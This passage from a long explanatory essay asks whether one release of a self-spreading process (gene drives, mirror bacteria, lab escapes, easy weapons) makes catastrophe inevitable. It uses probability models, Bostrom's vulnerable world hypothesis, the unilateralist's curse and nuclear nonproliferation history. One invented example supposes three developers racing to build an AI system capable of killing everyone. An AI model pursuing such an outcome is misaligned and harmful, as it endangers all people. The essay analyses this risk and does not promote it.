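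*Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation* (2020), a review for the European Food Safety Authority, described daisy-chain drives as theoretical and classed them as self-limiting but non-localised, so "local" may be the wrong word for them. They die out over time, but until then nothing stops them from spreading across borders. They also remain temporary only if their elements keep their arrangement. A mutation that allowed the first element to spread by itself would make the drive a lasting one.

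De Haas, Kläy and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling daisy quorum drive*, examined a drive that combines the two ideas. It begins as a daisy chain, which needs only a small release, and later becomes a high-threshold drive, which is less likely to spill over. This too is a model, and field evidence for any confined design would have to come from trials that the same worries have delayed.

UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* reported in autumn 2026 that nobody had yet released a gene-drive mosquito. Target Malaria, the research consortium that has taken the idea furthest, hopes to hold field trials in an African country by 2030. In the laboratory, one of its drives, which makes females sterile, controlled mosquito populations in large cages over a year, according to NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* (2026).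 In December 2025 the consortium published a second design, which produces mostly male offspring and eliminated caged populations.

Political support has not kept up. Burkina Faso suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025 and later ended the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Ali Tapsoba, who speaks for a coalition there that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium on the research because he thinks the ecological effects of fewer mosquitoes are unpredictable. Others want African governments to decide for themselves. About 50 specialists from 15 African countries met in Accra in May 2026 to discuss regulation. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, has asked who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release once it had begun. If the release used a homing drive, probably no one could.

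Delay also does harm. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures that UA.News quotes. But the delay shows that a process that needs only a few dozen mosquitoes to start has so far not started in the wild.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms, which, like a pair of gloves, have the same parts but can't replace each other. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms throughout. They don't exist, and they couldn't evolve from existing bacteria, because those would have to reverse all their molecules at once. Researchers had made mirror proteins and other components but no mirror organism that could reproduce as of September 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

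In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could escape much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to mirror bacteria or not at all. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host. Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them.

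The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They stressed that their analysis was uncertain and said most of them had begun as sceptics. They also thought countermeasures such as new antibiotics would protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could distribute them throughout the world's ecosystems.

If all of this is right, the harm reaches its maximum very early. A single escape could be enough to cause it, and unlike an influenza pandemic, the resulting spread might never end.

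Scientists mainly disagree about whether R would be above 1. Mirror bacteria would be short of food because many of the available nutrients would have the wrong handedness. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist quoted in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, expects them to be at a gross competitive disadvantage. He compares the alarm about them to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later.

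Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues model this competition in *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026). In their simplest model, natural bacteria have reached a stable population, reproducing as fast as they die, so their R is 1. A mirror cell then arrives that is worse at taking up a scarce nutrient but may also die less often. Its R is its uptake rate divided by its death rate, each measured relative to the natural bacteria. If it takes up the nutrient 60% as well and dies just as often, R is 0.6 and it disappears. If it dies half as often, R is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 and it can invade. A population started by a single cell would still die out about five times in six, but a spill from a laboratory culture could contain millions of cells.

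In May 2026, they concluded in their abstract that widespread establishment was "highly unlikely". In June they revised the abstract, dropping that conclusion and saying only that mirror life "might face severe limitations". Agashe, Binder and colleagues, several of whom had signed the warning in *Science*, thought even the revised paper too reassuring (*Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”*, 2026). They pointed out that the models in which mirror bacteria fail to establish themselves mostly give mirror and ordinary bacteria the same death rate. But in soil, surface water and living tissue, predators, viruses and immune systems cause much of the death among ordinary bacteria, and mirror bacteria would avoid many of these threats. When the models include a predator that eats only ordinary bacteria, mirror bacteria can invade.

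The critics have the stronger argument, because the models omit the advantage that caused the alarm. But the critics haven't shown that R is above 1 either. They grant that the answer probably depends on the environment and the particular bacterium, and nobody has measured the organism's death rate because it doesn't exist. The proceedings of a National Academies workshop (2026) also noted that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking and that views differ.

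The immune system may also cope better with mirror organisms than the warning suggests. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, observed that some natural bacteria already have coats made of right-handed amino acids, and that the body can make antibodies against them. But the body probably could not mount the stronger responses that depend on cutting a protein into pieces, so they would not want anyone to rely on this defence. They concluded that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits, and argued that if an escape could threaten humanity's existence, people have to take even the remotest chance of one seriously.

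A laboratory might try to make a small amount of mirror life safely by designing the bacteria to depend on a nutrient that nature does not supply, which would bring R below 1 outdoors. Adamala and colleagues judged this safeguard insufficient. Evolution or human error could undo the dependence, and accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories. Other people could also remove the safeguard deliberately, or repeat the work without it. They therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, with or without built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerges that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted regulators to forbid research with that goal, funders to refuse to support it, and governments to consider controls on some of the technologies that lead to it.

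Restraint has some unusual advantages here. Two of the signatories wrote for Think Global Health that several of the people calling for restraint had been working towards the technology themselves. DeMarco, in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025), reports that opinion turned quickly. According to the biologist John Glass, none of the 80 or 90 specialists at a 2018 US National Science Foundation workshop thought mirror cells were a bad idea, and several groups received money to begin work. Estimates in the same article suggest that making a mirror cell would take another ten to thirty years and cost about half a billion dollars.

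Glass's institute, the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), rejects the forecast in step 4. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that "the path to mirror bacteria is not inevitable", because the work would be long and expensive and nobody has a strong argument for its usefulness. Chemists can already make the mirror molecules that might be useful in medicine. These practical reasons give more hope than any promise of good behaviour, though they would weaken if the cost fell or somebody found a use for the bacteria.

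Others are less confident. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) summarises a report by the research organisation RAND. RAND expects that some scientists may go ahead because they doubt the danger or believe they can control it. Containment might also become impossible with the first successful experiment, so RAND wants governments to act before then and to seek collective restraint, above all with China. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. Kate Adamala, whose name appears first on the *Science* warning, wants a treaty that bans mirror cells worldwide, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists weigh the risks of mirror life*.

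None of these proposals is binding on laboratories. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor. How long restraint can last also depends on how many groups eventually become able to try to create mirror life.

### Smaller versions of a self-spreading process

Partial execution is impossible in principle only if every useful version of the process has a reproduction number (R) above 1 wherever it might escape, and nobody can lower R afterwards. Otherwise, the problem is the current design.

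If the aim is local, a homing drive's spread is clearly a design problem. Someone who wants rats off one island needs a drive that works only there, and nothing in genetics forbids it, although engineers haven't shown that they can confine one outdoors. For malaria in Africa, the spread that rules out a small trial is also much of the benefit, because a small release could reach mosquitoes across the continent, while a confined version would need many releases.

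Mirror bacteria come closer to impossibility in principle, but it still matters why the safeguards would fail. The bacteria could evolve past a safeguard without anyone deciding to let them, and a large culture gives them many chances to do so. A scientist could also remove a safeguard, but that is a decision other people can try to prevent. This second danger falls under step 3, the premise about what policy can achieve, and the biology alone cannot establish it.

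People can also do less by leaving out the part that reproduces. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, which might yield longer-lasting drugs, and Imperiale and Casadevall also thought these molecules worth pursuing. They warned that nobody knows the long-term effects of very stable mirror proteins in the body or the environment. But a protein does not copy itself, so if one turned out to be a harmful pollutant, factories could reduce the harm by making less of it.

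## Why one occurrence somewhere can become near-certain

A process that could spread from a single start may never start. Step 3 of the argument, that no feasible policy holds the amount at zero, therefore needs evidence that the process is likely to start. The usual evidence is the number of opportunities, since many people will be able to start the process over many years.

### Many small chances

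Let p be the probability that one attempt starts the process, so that 1 − p is the probability that it doesn't. If N attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that none of them starts it is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The probability P of at least one start is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose ten laboratories keep a dangerous virus for fifty years. If each year at each laboratory counts as one attempt, N is 500. The table gives the chance of at least one escape in that time if all ten stay open and if some close at the start.

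| Chance of escape per laboratory per year | Ten laboratories | Five laboratories | One laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39% | 22% | 5% |
| 1% | 99% | 92% | 39% |

If each laboratory has a 0.1% chance of an escape each year, closing half the laboratories cuts the chance of at least one escape by nearly half, but at 1% it cuts it very little. The results differ because Np, the expected number of escapes over the fifty years, is 0.5 at the lower rate and 5 at the higher. When Np is small, two or more escapes are rare, so P is close to Np and falls almost in proportion to it. When Np is 5, halving it still leaves 2.5 expected escapes, so there will usually be at least one.

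Even when Np is large, a deep enough cut makes a pandemic much less likely, though no milder. If each laboratory has a 1% chance a year of starting one, going from five laboratories to one lowers the chance over 50 years from 92% to 39%. Anyone who says that many chances make an event inevitable therefore has to show that Np is well above 1. It must be about 3 for a probability of 95%, and about 4.6 for 99%.

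The formula also treats all the laboratories as equally dangerous. If nine careful laboratories each have a 0.01% chance of an escape per year and a careless one has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one escape within fifty years is 42%. Closing five of the careful laboratories lowers it only to 41%, while closing the careless one lowers it to 4%. A policy that could never cover every laboratory might therefore still remove most of the risk by closing the careless one.

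### Many years

The hazard rate is the chance that an event occurs in a given period if it has not occurred before. If the hazard rate is a constant h per year, the probability of getting through T years without the event is (1 − h)^T. For any h above zero, however small, this probability shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the event becomes near-certain over a long enough period.

That conclusion fails if the hazard rate falls fast enough. The event is certain only if the yearly hazard rates add up to infinity. If the rate starts at 1% and falls by 3% of its current value each year, the yearly rates add up to 0.01 / 0.03, or one third, and the chance that the event ever happens is about 28%.

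| Hazard rate | Chance within 50 years | Chance within 200 years | Chance of ever happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, constant | 39% | 87% | 100% |
| 0.5% a year, constant | 22% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% at first, falling by 3% a year | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| 0.5% at first, falling by 3% a year | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Even a sound proof that something will happen eventually can be useless. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on. The rates add up to infinity, so the event is certain to happen eventually, but it would take about 10^30 years to become more likely than not.

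If the yearly hazard rate h is constant, lowering it lengthens the expected wait for the event. Let W be that wait in years. One year always passes, and with probability 1 − h the event hasn't happened and the wait begins again, so W = 1 + (1 − h)W, which gives W = 1/h. Halving the rate therefore doubles the expected wait, for example from 100 years at 1% to 200 years at 0.5%. For someone with eighty years to live, that reduction lowers the chance of seeing the event from 55% to 33%.

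Delay is worth more if a defence may arrive in the meantime. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance, d, that somebody completes a vaccine that makes the virus harmless. The probability that the virus escapes before then is about h / (h + d), which is a third when the hazard rate h is 1% and a fifth when it is 0.5%. Halving the hazard rate therefore not only postpones the pandemic but prevents it entirely in two fifths of the cases where it would have happened.

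The forecast in step 4 therefore depends on whether the hazard rate will rise, stay level or fall, and mathematics cannot settle that. There are several general arguments that it will rise or is already high.

### The completion conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a reason to expect a rise. Its completion conjecture holds that continued research will eventually yield every important basic capability. A field may go unfunded for decades, but instruments and general understanding improve in the meantime, until even a tiny effort is enough. If so, people's current choices about what to research would affect when they attain capabilities, but not which ones they eventually attain.

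Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. The second possibility is lasting restraint, which step 3 denies. Citing the conjecture to support step 3 therefore comes close to assuming the conclusion.

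Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, offers examples in its favour. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight with an airscrew, and helicopters came a few centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg notes that engineers could probably have built it in Babbage's lifetime, because workshops could already make the parts precisely enough. So the example also shows that a feasible invention can go unbuilt for more than a century and a half. Examples of this kind are also a biased sample, because an idea that nobody ever carries out is unlikely to become famous.

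Sandberg accepts that the conjecture cannot be strictly true. Resources and time are finite, and the number of possible machines grows so fast with the number of parts that nobody will ever build some quite simple ones. He finds this objection uninteresting because he cares about whether an advanced civilisation, or even a small group within it, could achieve a capability if it wanted to. But that claim is weaker than the conjecture, because people who could do something will do it only if they want to and nobody stops them.

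Bostrom wrote that obtaining a capability does not imply that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. The distinction between having a capability and using it matters little for some processes. If mirror bacteria are as dangerous as the 2024 warning in *Science* suggested, growing them in a laboratory already creates most of the risk. But people may build a weapon without ever using it, and in such cases the conjecture implies only that somebody will be able to start the process.

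The conjecture doesn't specify when technologies will arrive, and the order in which they arrive can matter as much as whether they do. Sandberg sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines. He thinks that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. He expects that somebody will eventually develop deadly technologies that are cheap and easy to hide, despite any bans. But he also calls this threat a good reason to try to stop the conjecture from coming true and to speed up protective technologies.

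### Easy nuclear weapons

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* what would have happened if Szilard had found that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass were enough to make one.

In the thought experiment, Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to keep silent without explaining why, and explaining spreads the secret. If he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics, the students and professors shut out by the ban wonder what the danger is, and some of them work it out. Scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. Governments can confiscate window panes and batteries, but not every piece of glass. Bostrom expects the loss of many cities even in the more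 optimistic version.

From this Bostrom develops the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the gravest crimes, and the world has no dependable way to solve problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

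The argument uses the formula for P with a very large N. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each of them could make a bomb, halving their number would still leave thousands who could.

Easy nuclear weapons nevertheless lack early saturation, because each bomb destroys one city. Halving the number of people who set off bombs would roughly halve the number of cities lost, a very large gain even if civilisation were still in danger. Another of Bostrom's scenarios, "moderately easy bio-doom", fits the inevitability thesis better. In it, a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to prepare a biological agent, and a single release kills billions. He expects this would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

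Bostrom also suggests that halving the residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future technology would let one person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. There are about four such steps between a million people and the whole of humanity. Halving the number of willing people doubles how destructive the technology must be to cause the same total harm. That doubling is only about 0.3 of a step, or roughly 8% of the four-step range.

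His hypothesis also covers cases with few actors and a large p. If submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, a nuclear power might survive almost unharmed by striking first but would be destroyed if it waited. Two states in this position would be enough to make war likely, even if neither had unusual motives.

Still, Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says it does not imply doom. He considers a general halt to technological development unrealistic and ruinous, but recommends avoiding particular lines of work, such as developing a cheaper way to enrich uranium with lasers. He thinks gaining a little time can help even if every dangerous technology is bound to arrive. In a technology's first years, only specialists in a certain type of laboratory may be able to use it, and screening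 the people who work there more closely could then lower the risk considerably.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If the urn contains one and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it. The comparison assumes that a ball has its colour before anyone draws it and that nobody can see the colour in advance.

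In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković disputes the idea that invention is unpredictable. He thinks that treating it as random seems to beg the question, because it leaves governments nothing to do but police technologies after they appear. Engineers build each technology in explicit steps from earlier ones, so researchers could map what is possible, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom had anticipated some of this by suggesting that the balls could have textures that hint at their colours, and elastic bands that make one ball pull others out with it. A map would help only if people agreed to avoid what it marked, and it would be just as useful to somebody looking for a weapon.

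In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) gives a reason to doubt that the balls' colours are fixed. He once thought that physics and the existing level of technology determined whether simple "recipes for ruin" exist, but he now thinks it also depends on accidents of history. For instance, whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends on what people's immune systems can already recognise. A vaccine could therefore turn a black ball grey before anyone draws it.

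Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin inert coating. The inhabitants would never have seen fire and would think it impossible until they understood enough chemistry to start one that burned across the planet. Earth could have a similar weakness that nobody has noticed. Nielsen also describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which ruinous capabilities of this kind are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays as weak as it is now, and he sees a range of positions between the two.

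The number of people who could use a technology, N, depends heavily on its cost. By Nielsen's account, the American project to build the first atomic bombs cost more than $20 billion in today's money, and seventy-three years after Hiroshima only nine states had nuclear weapons. But he calculates that the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. N stays small because bomb material is scarce, and a cheaper way of making it would increase N.

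Whether harm is becoming easier to cause is disputed. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage than before, whether with guns, germs, aeroplanes or computer hacking. He also worried that very unlikely, extreme cases make a poor basis for policy. The lack of a past trend doesn't rule out a future technology that makes it easier to cause harm, but it means that a rising hazard rate is so far an assumption.

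Ćirković adds that the size of the apocalyptic residual isn't fixed either. He suggests that totalitarian regimes and ideologies drive many people into it, and that opposing them would shrink it. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence. And if Bostrom's estimate is roughly right, even a large reduction would do little to reduce the danger from a technology that everyone could use.

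### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful act can become likely even if nobody wants destruction. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want the common good, any one of whom can carry out a project alone. Each person independently estimates the project's value and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the project is harmful, one person who overestimates its value enough will still carry it out, even if the group's average estimate is sound.

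In their model, an estimate is the true value V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x, a person wrongly approves a harmful project with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of N people does so is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and gives V in standard deviations, the usual measure of typical error size.

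| Number of people able to act | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% | 13% |

Australia's rabbits are one of their examples. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". They multiplied and became the country's most reviled pest. Because the rabbits spread on their own, one person who underestimated the harm was enough to start the process.

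The inevitability thesis is about the worst harms, and the argument applies less well to these when people can recognize them in advance. If people can see that a project would be terrible, few of them will misjudge it badly enough to go ahead. In the table, the chance that at least one of ten people goes ahead with a project of value −3 is only about 1%. The curse is strongest for projects that are moderately bad, or whose harm is hard to estimate.

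Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but doubts that it describes most of public life. He notes that most cities could probably afford to cool the planet by putting sulphates into the stratosphere, but one seems very unlikely to do so over the rest of the world's objections. International negotiations make governments share what they know, and regulators catch many mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests are designed to find such dangers.

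He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Rare disasters leave little data, so people who study them reach very different views. In the model, this disagreement means larger errors, so a disaster of the same size is fewer standard deviations below zero. If the typical error were three times as large, a value of −3 would become −1, and the chance that at least one of ten people acts would rise from 1% to 82%.

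Bostrom and colleagues also show that a simple rule could make a harmful project much less likely. If four people know that projects are worth zero on average and vary in value about as much as their estimates err, each does best to act only when their own estimate is above 1. In their model, this rule lowers the chance of carrying out a project worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. If one of the four ignores the rule, the chance of the harmful project rises only to 21%. Among five people, a majority vote cuts that chance from 58% to 3%, but all five must respect the result.

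*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that history doesn't clearly favour deferring to the group. Mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress, and Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have objected. The paper adds that successes may simply be more memorable than failures. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses the concession against the paper. The two disagree about whether such exceptions do good, but both accept that somebody often defies the group, which is what step 3 depends on.

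### Attempts that succeed or fail together

The formula for P assumes that attempts are independent, but their outcomes often depend on the same unknown fact. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If they had been wrong, the first test could have ended life on Earth. Because they were right, any number of later tests of similar bombs carried almost none of this risk. Multiplying a small chance by the number of tests would have greatly exaggerated the danger.

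The same applies when nobody knows whether a process is possible at all. Suppose the average chance of 1% a year for each of the ten laboratories comes from two equally likely cases, one in which the virus can never infect people and one in which each laboratory has a 2% chance a year of starting a pandemic. The chance of a pandemic over fifty years is then 50%, not 99%, and a thousand more laboratories could not raise it above 50%. Any shared uncertainty about p makes at least one occurrence less likely than the formula gives for the average p.

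Correlation between attempts matters less when each attempt is very likely to succeed. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All of them being wrong corresponds to every attempt failing. For a panel of 14, the chance of this is one in twenty million if their errors are independent, about one in 2,000 with a correlation of 0.2, and about one in 66 with a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 therefore makes total failure about 300,000 times as likely as it is with independent errors, but at least one adviser is still right more than 98% of the time.

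Shared causes make an occurrence less certain, but they also make reducing the number of attempts less useful. In the example with the uncertain virus, closing five of the ten laboratories lowers the chance of a pandemic only from 50% to 49.7%. It would help much more to find out safely whether the virus can infect people, and to close all ten if it can.

### One developer among three

When an occurrence is nearly certain, each actor can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little. In an invented example from an online discussion of AI companies, three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and its system has a 10% chance of being safe enough to spare humanity and prevent later dangerous ones.

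| Developers at work | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Increase due to the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

If one of the three developers stops and the others carry on, the chance of catastrophe falls by only 2.9 percentage points. Philosophers would call the catastrophe overdetermined, because it has more causes than it needs. The reductions from each developer stopping alone add up to less than 9 points, but if all three stopped together, the chance would fall by the full 89. Whether "someone else will do it" excuses any of them is a separate, moral question.

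Overdetermination requires a high risk. If each of the three developers had only a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk would be about 3%, and each developer would contribute almost exactly a third of it.

An agreement changes how much each developer can lower the risk by stopping. Suppose three developers would each abandon their project to lower the risk by at least ten points, but not for less. While all three are working, each carries on, because stopping would lower the risk by only 2.9 points. If one leaves anyway, each of the other two has a reason to stop, because doing so would now lower the risk by 14.4 points. Once only one is left, it can lower the risk by 72 points by stopping. The figure of 2.9 is therefore correct only if nobody reacts to the first departure.

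Rivalry can also make every developer more careless. If one developer's departure let the other two work more slowly, and this raised the chance of a safe system from 10% to 20%, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 12.5 points, from 89.3% to 76.8%, even though neither rival stopped.

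## Technologies that were held back and technologies that were not

Governments and scientists have tried to hold back many technologies, and the results are the best available evidence on step 3. Both sides usually cite nuclear weapons. People who think dangerous inventions are unstoppable point out that Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and that American bombs destroyed two cities twelve years later. Their opponents point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

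### Nuclear weapons

The damage from a nuclear war levels off as the number of bombs rises. The American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that if 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy a country's economy, it would matter little that one side had 2,000 and the other 6,000. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has since fallen to about 12,000. By Brodie's reasoning, the damage from an all-out war would have fallen by a much smaller proportion.

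Two thousand bombs is a long way from zero, even though it is only about 3% of 70,000 and so looks like early saturation. The first ten would do only a small part of the harm. Going from the first bomb to the two-thousandth takes years, a great deal of money and factories that other governments can see, so those governments have time to act before the worst harm is possible. They have almost no time to do so with a pandemic virus.

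The worst nuclear war would take many bombs but only two states, and the world has had two states with large arsenals for more than half a century. Each additional nuclear state adds little to that worst case, but it adds ways for a war to start. Efforts to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons are therefore useful mainly because they make war less likely, just as closing laboratories makes an escape less likely.

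Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have gone better than many people expected. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 there were seven, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, and India, which had tested a device the year before. South Africa later built six bombs and dismantled them. The low count doesn't refute Kennedy's forecast, because the forecast was conditional. The efforts may have worked, or states may have wanted the bomb less than he feared.

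*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Ten states have built their own nuclear weapons, the nine that have them today and South Africa. If each programme belonged to a different state, between two thirds and three quarters of them never produced a weapon, though some of these never got beyond discussion.

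This is a good record for nuclear weapons, because a world with nine nuclear states is very probably safer than one with thirty. But it would be disastrous for a process in which one success does the worst harm. If 31 programmes each had an independent 70% chance of stopping, the chance that all of them stopped would be about one in 60,000.

Governments achieved this by restricting raw materials, processes and key components. Sandberg notes that the general principles got out, but that the engineering is demanding enough to make such restrictions possible. He thinks the system has depended more on political pressure than on law. Secrecy has also helped in places. A 1952 American law allows the government to order inventors to keep a patent secret, and officials have used it for a method of enriching uranium with lasers. According to Sandberg, such orders reduced later inventions based on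 the secret ones, even after the government lifted the orders.

### Can people uninvent the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people could in a sense uninvent nuclear weapons, contrary to a familiar objection to abolishing them. Their argument depends on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, such as an experienced designer's sense of which small change will ruin a weapon. People pass it on mainly by working together.

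The physicists who built the first atomic bomb underestimated how much engineering it would take. In a summary of their paper for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that the physicists had expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had not foreseen.

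MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons would be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense" if designers stopped work and trained no successors. The documents would survive, but a state that started again would have to reinvent much of the craft. They thought a nuclear test ban could also erode these skills, even if nobody disarmed.

After nuclear testing stopped, weapons scientists tried to use simulations to train a new generation to look after the weapons (Gusterson 2005). Designers worried that even a new glue in an ageing weapon might stop it working. This supports the claim that confidence decays without practice. But the weapons stayed in service, and governments that want to keep the bomb will also pay to keep the skills, so uninvention needs a decision to disarm first.

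It also matters how much of the difficulty of building a bomb lies in skill. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives an admittedly incomplete list of what a country needs, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, chemists, computing power, money and a place to test. Someone who reinvented the bomb would have far better computers than Los Alamos had, and would know from the start that it works. If tools improve faster than skills fade, the bomb becomes easier to reinvent. Skills would matter most if somebody found a cheap way to make the enriched uranium or plutonium, because they would then be much of the remaining obstacle.

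Some opponents of nuclear weapons think the debate about uninvention is a mistake. Inkstick's *How to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons Part IV* calls "disinvention" an imaginary process. It compares the argument that nuclear weapons are permanent because they can't be disinvented to claiming that a person will live for ever because nobody can be "reverse-born". An article from History News Network gives the example of hand mortars, early guns for throwing grenades. Soldiers gave them up because they were dangerous to use and did little good, although nobody had outlawed them or forgotten how to make them.

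The hand mortar shows that people can know how to make a weapon and still have none. It is weaker evidence about whether governments would give up nuclear weapons, because a hand mortar endangered the soldier who fired it, whereas governments with nuclear weapons believe that their arsenals prevent attacks. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings. Losing tacit knowledge is one part of this unmaking, and it makes rearming harder but not impossible.

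The argument is useful for step 3 because lost skills cause delay. If a state needs years of work by a large staff to rebuild a weapon, other states have time to notice and object. Lost skills would give much less protection against a process that a small team could start in secret.

### Five shorter cases

Nuclear weapons are unusual in needing rare material and large plants. The next table compares five other technologies that governments tried to restrict.

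| Technology | Who wanted it | How visible it was | What governments did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A few states | Hard to tell from medical research | Treaty of 1972, without inspectors | Little known use, but a large secret programme |
| Blinding lasers | Some armed forces, not strongly | Injuries would be obvious | Ban adopted in 1995, before use in battle | Close to zero |
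| Human reproductive cloning | Very few people | Small clinics could try it | Bans in most countries | Close to zero |
| Encryption software | Businesses and private users | Almost invisible, since code is easy to copy | American export controls | Some delay |
| Recreational drugs | Many millions of people | Small workshops and hidden routes | Prohibition almost everywhere | Widespread use |

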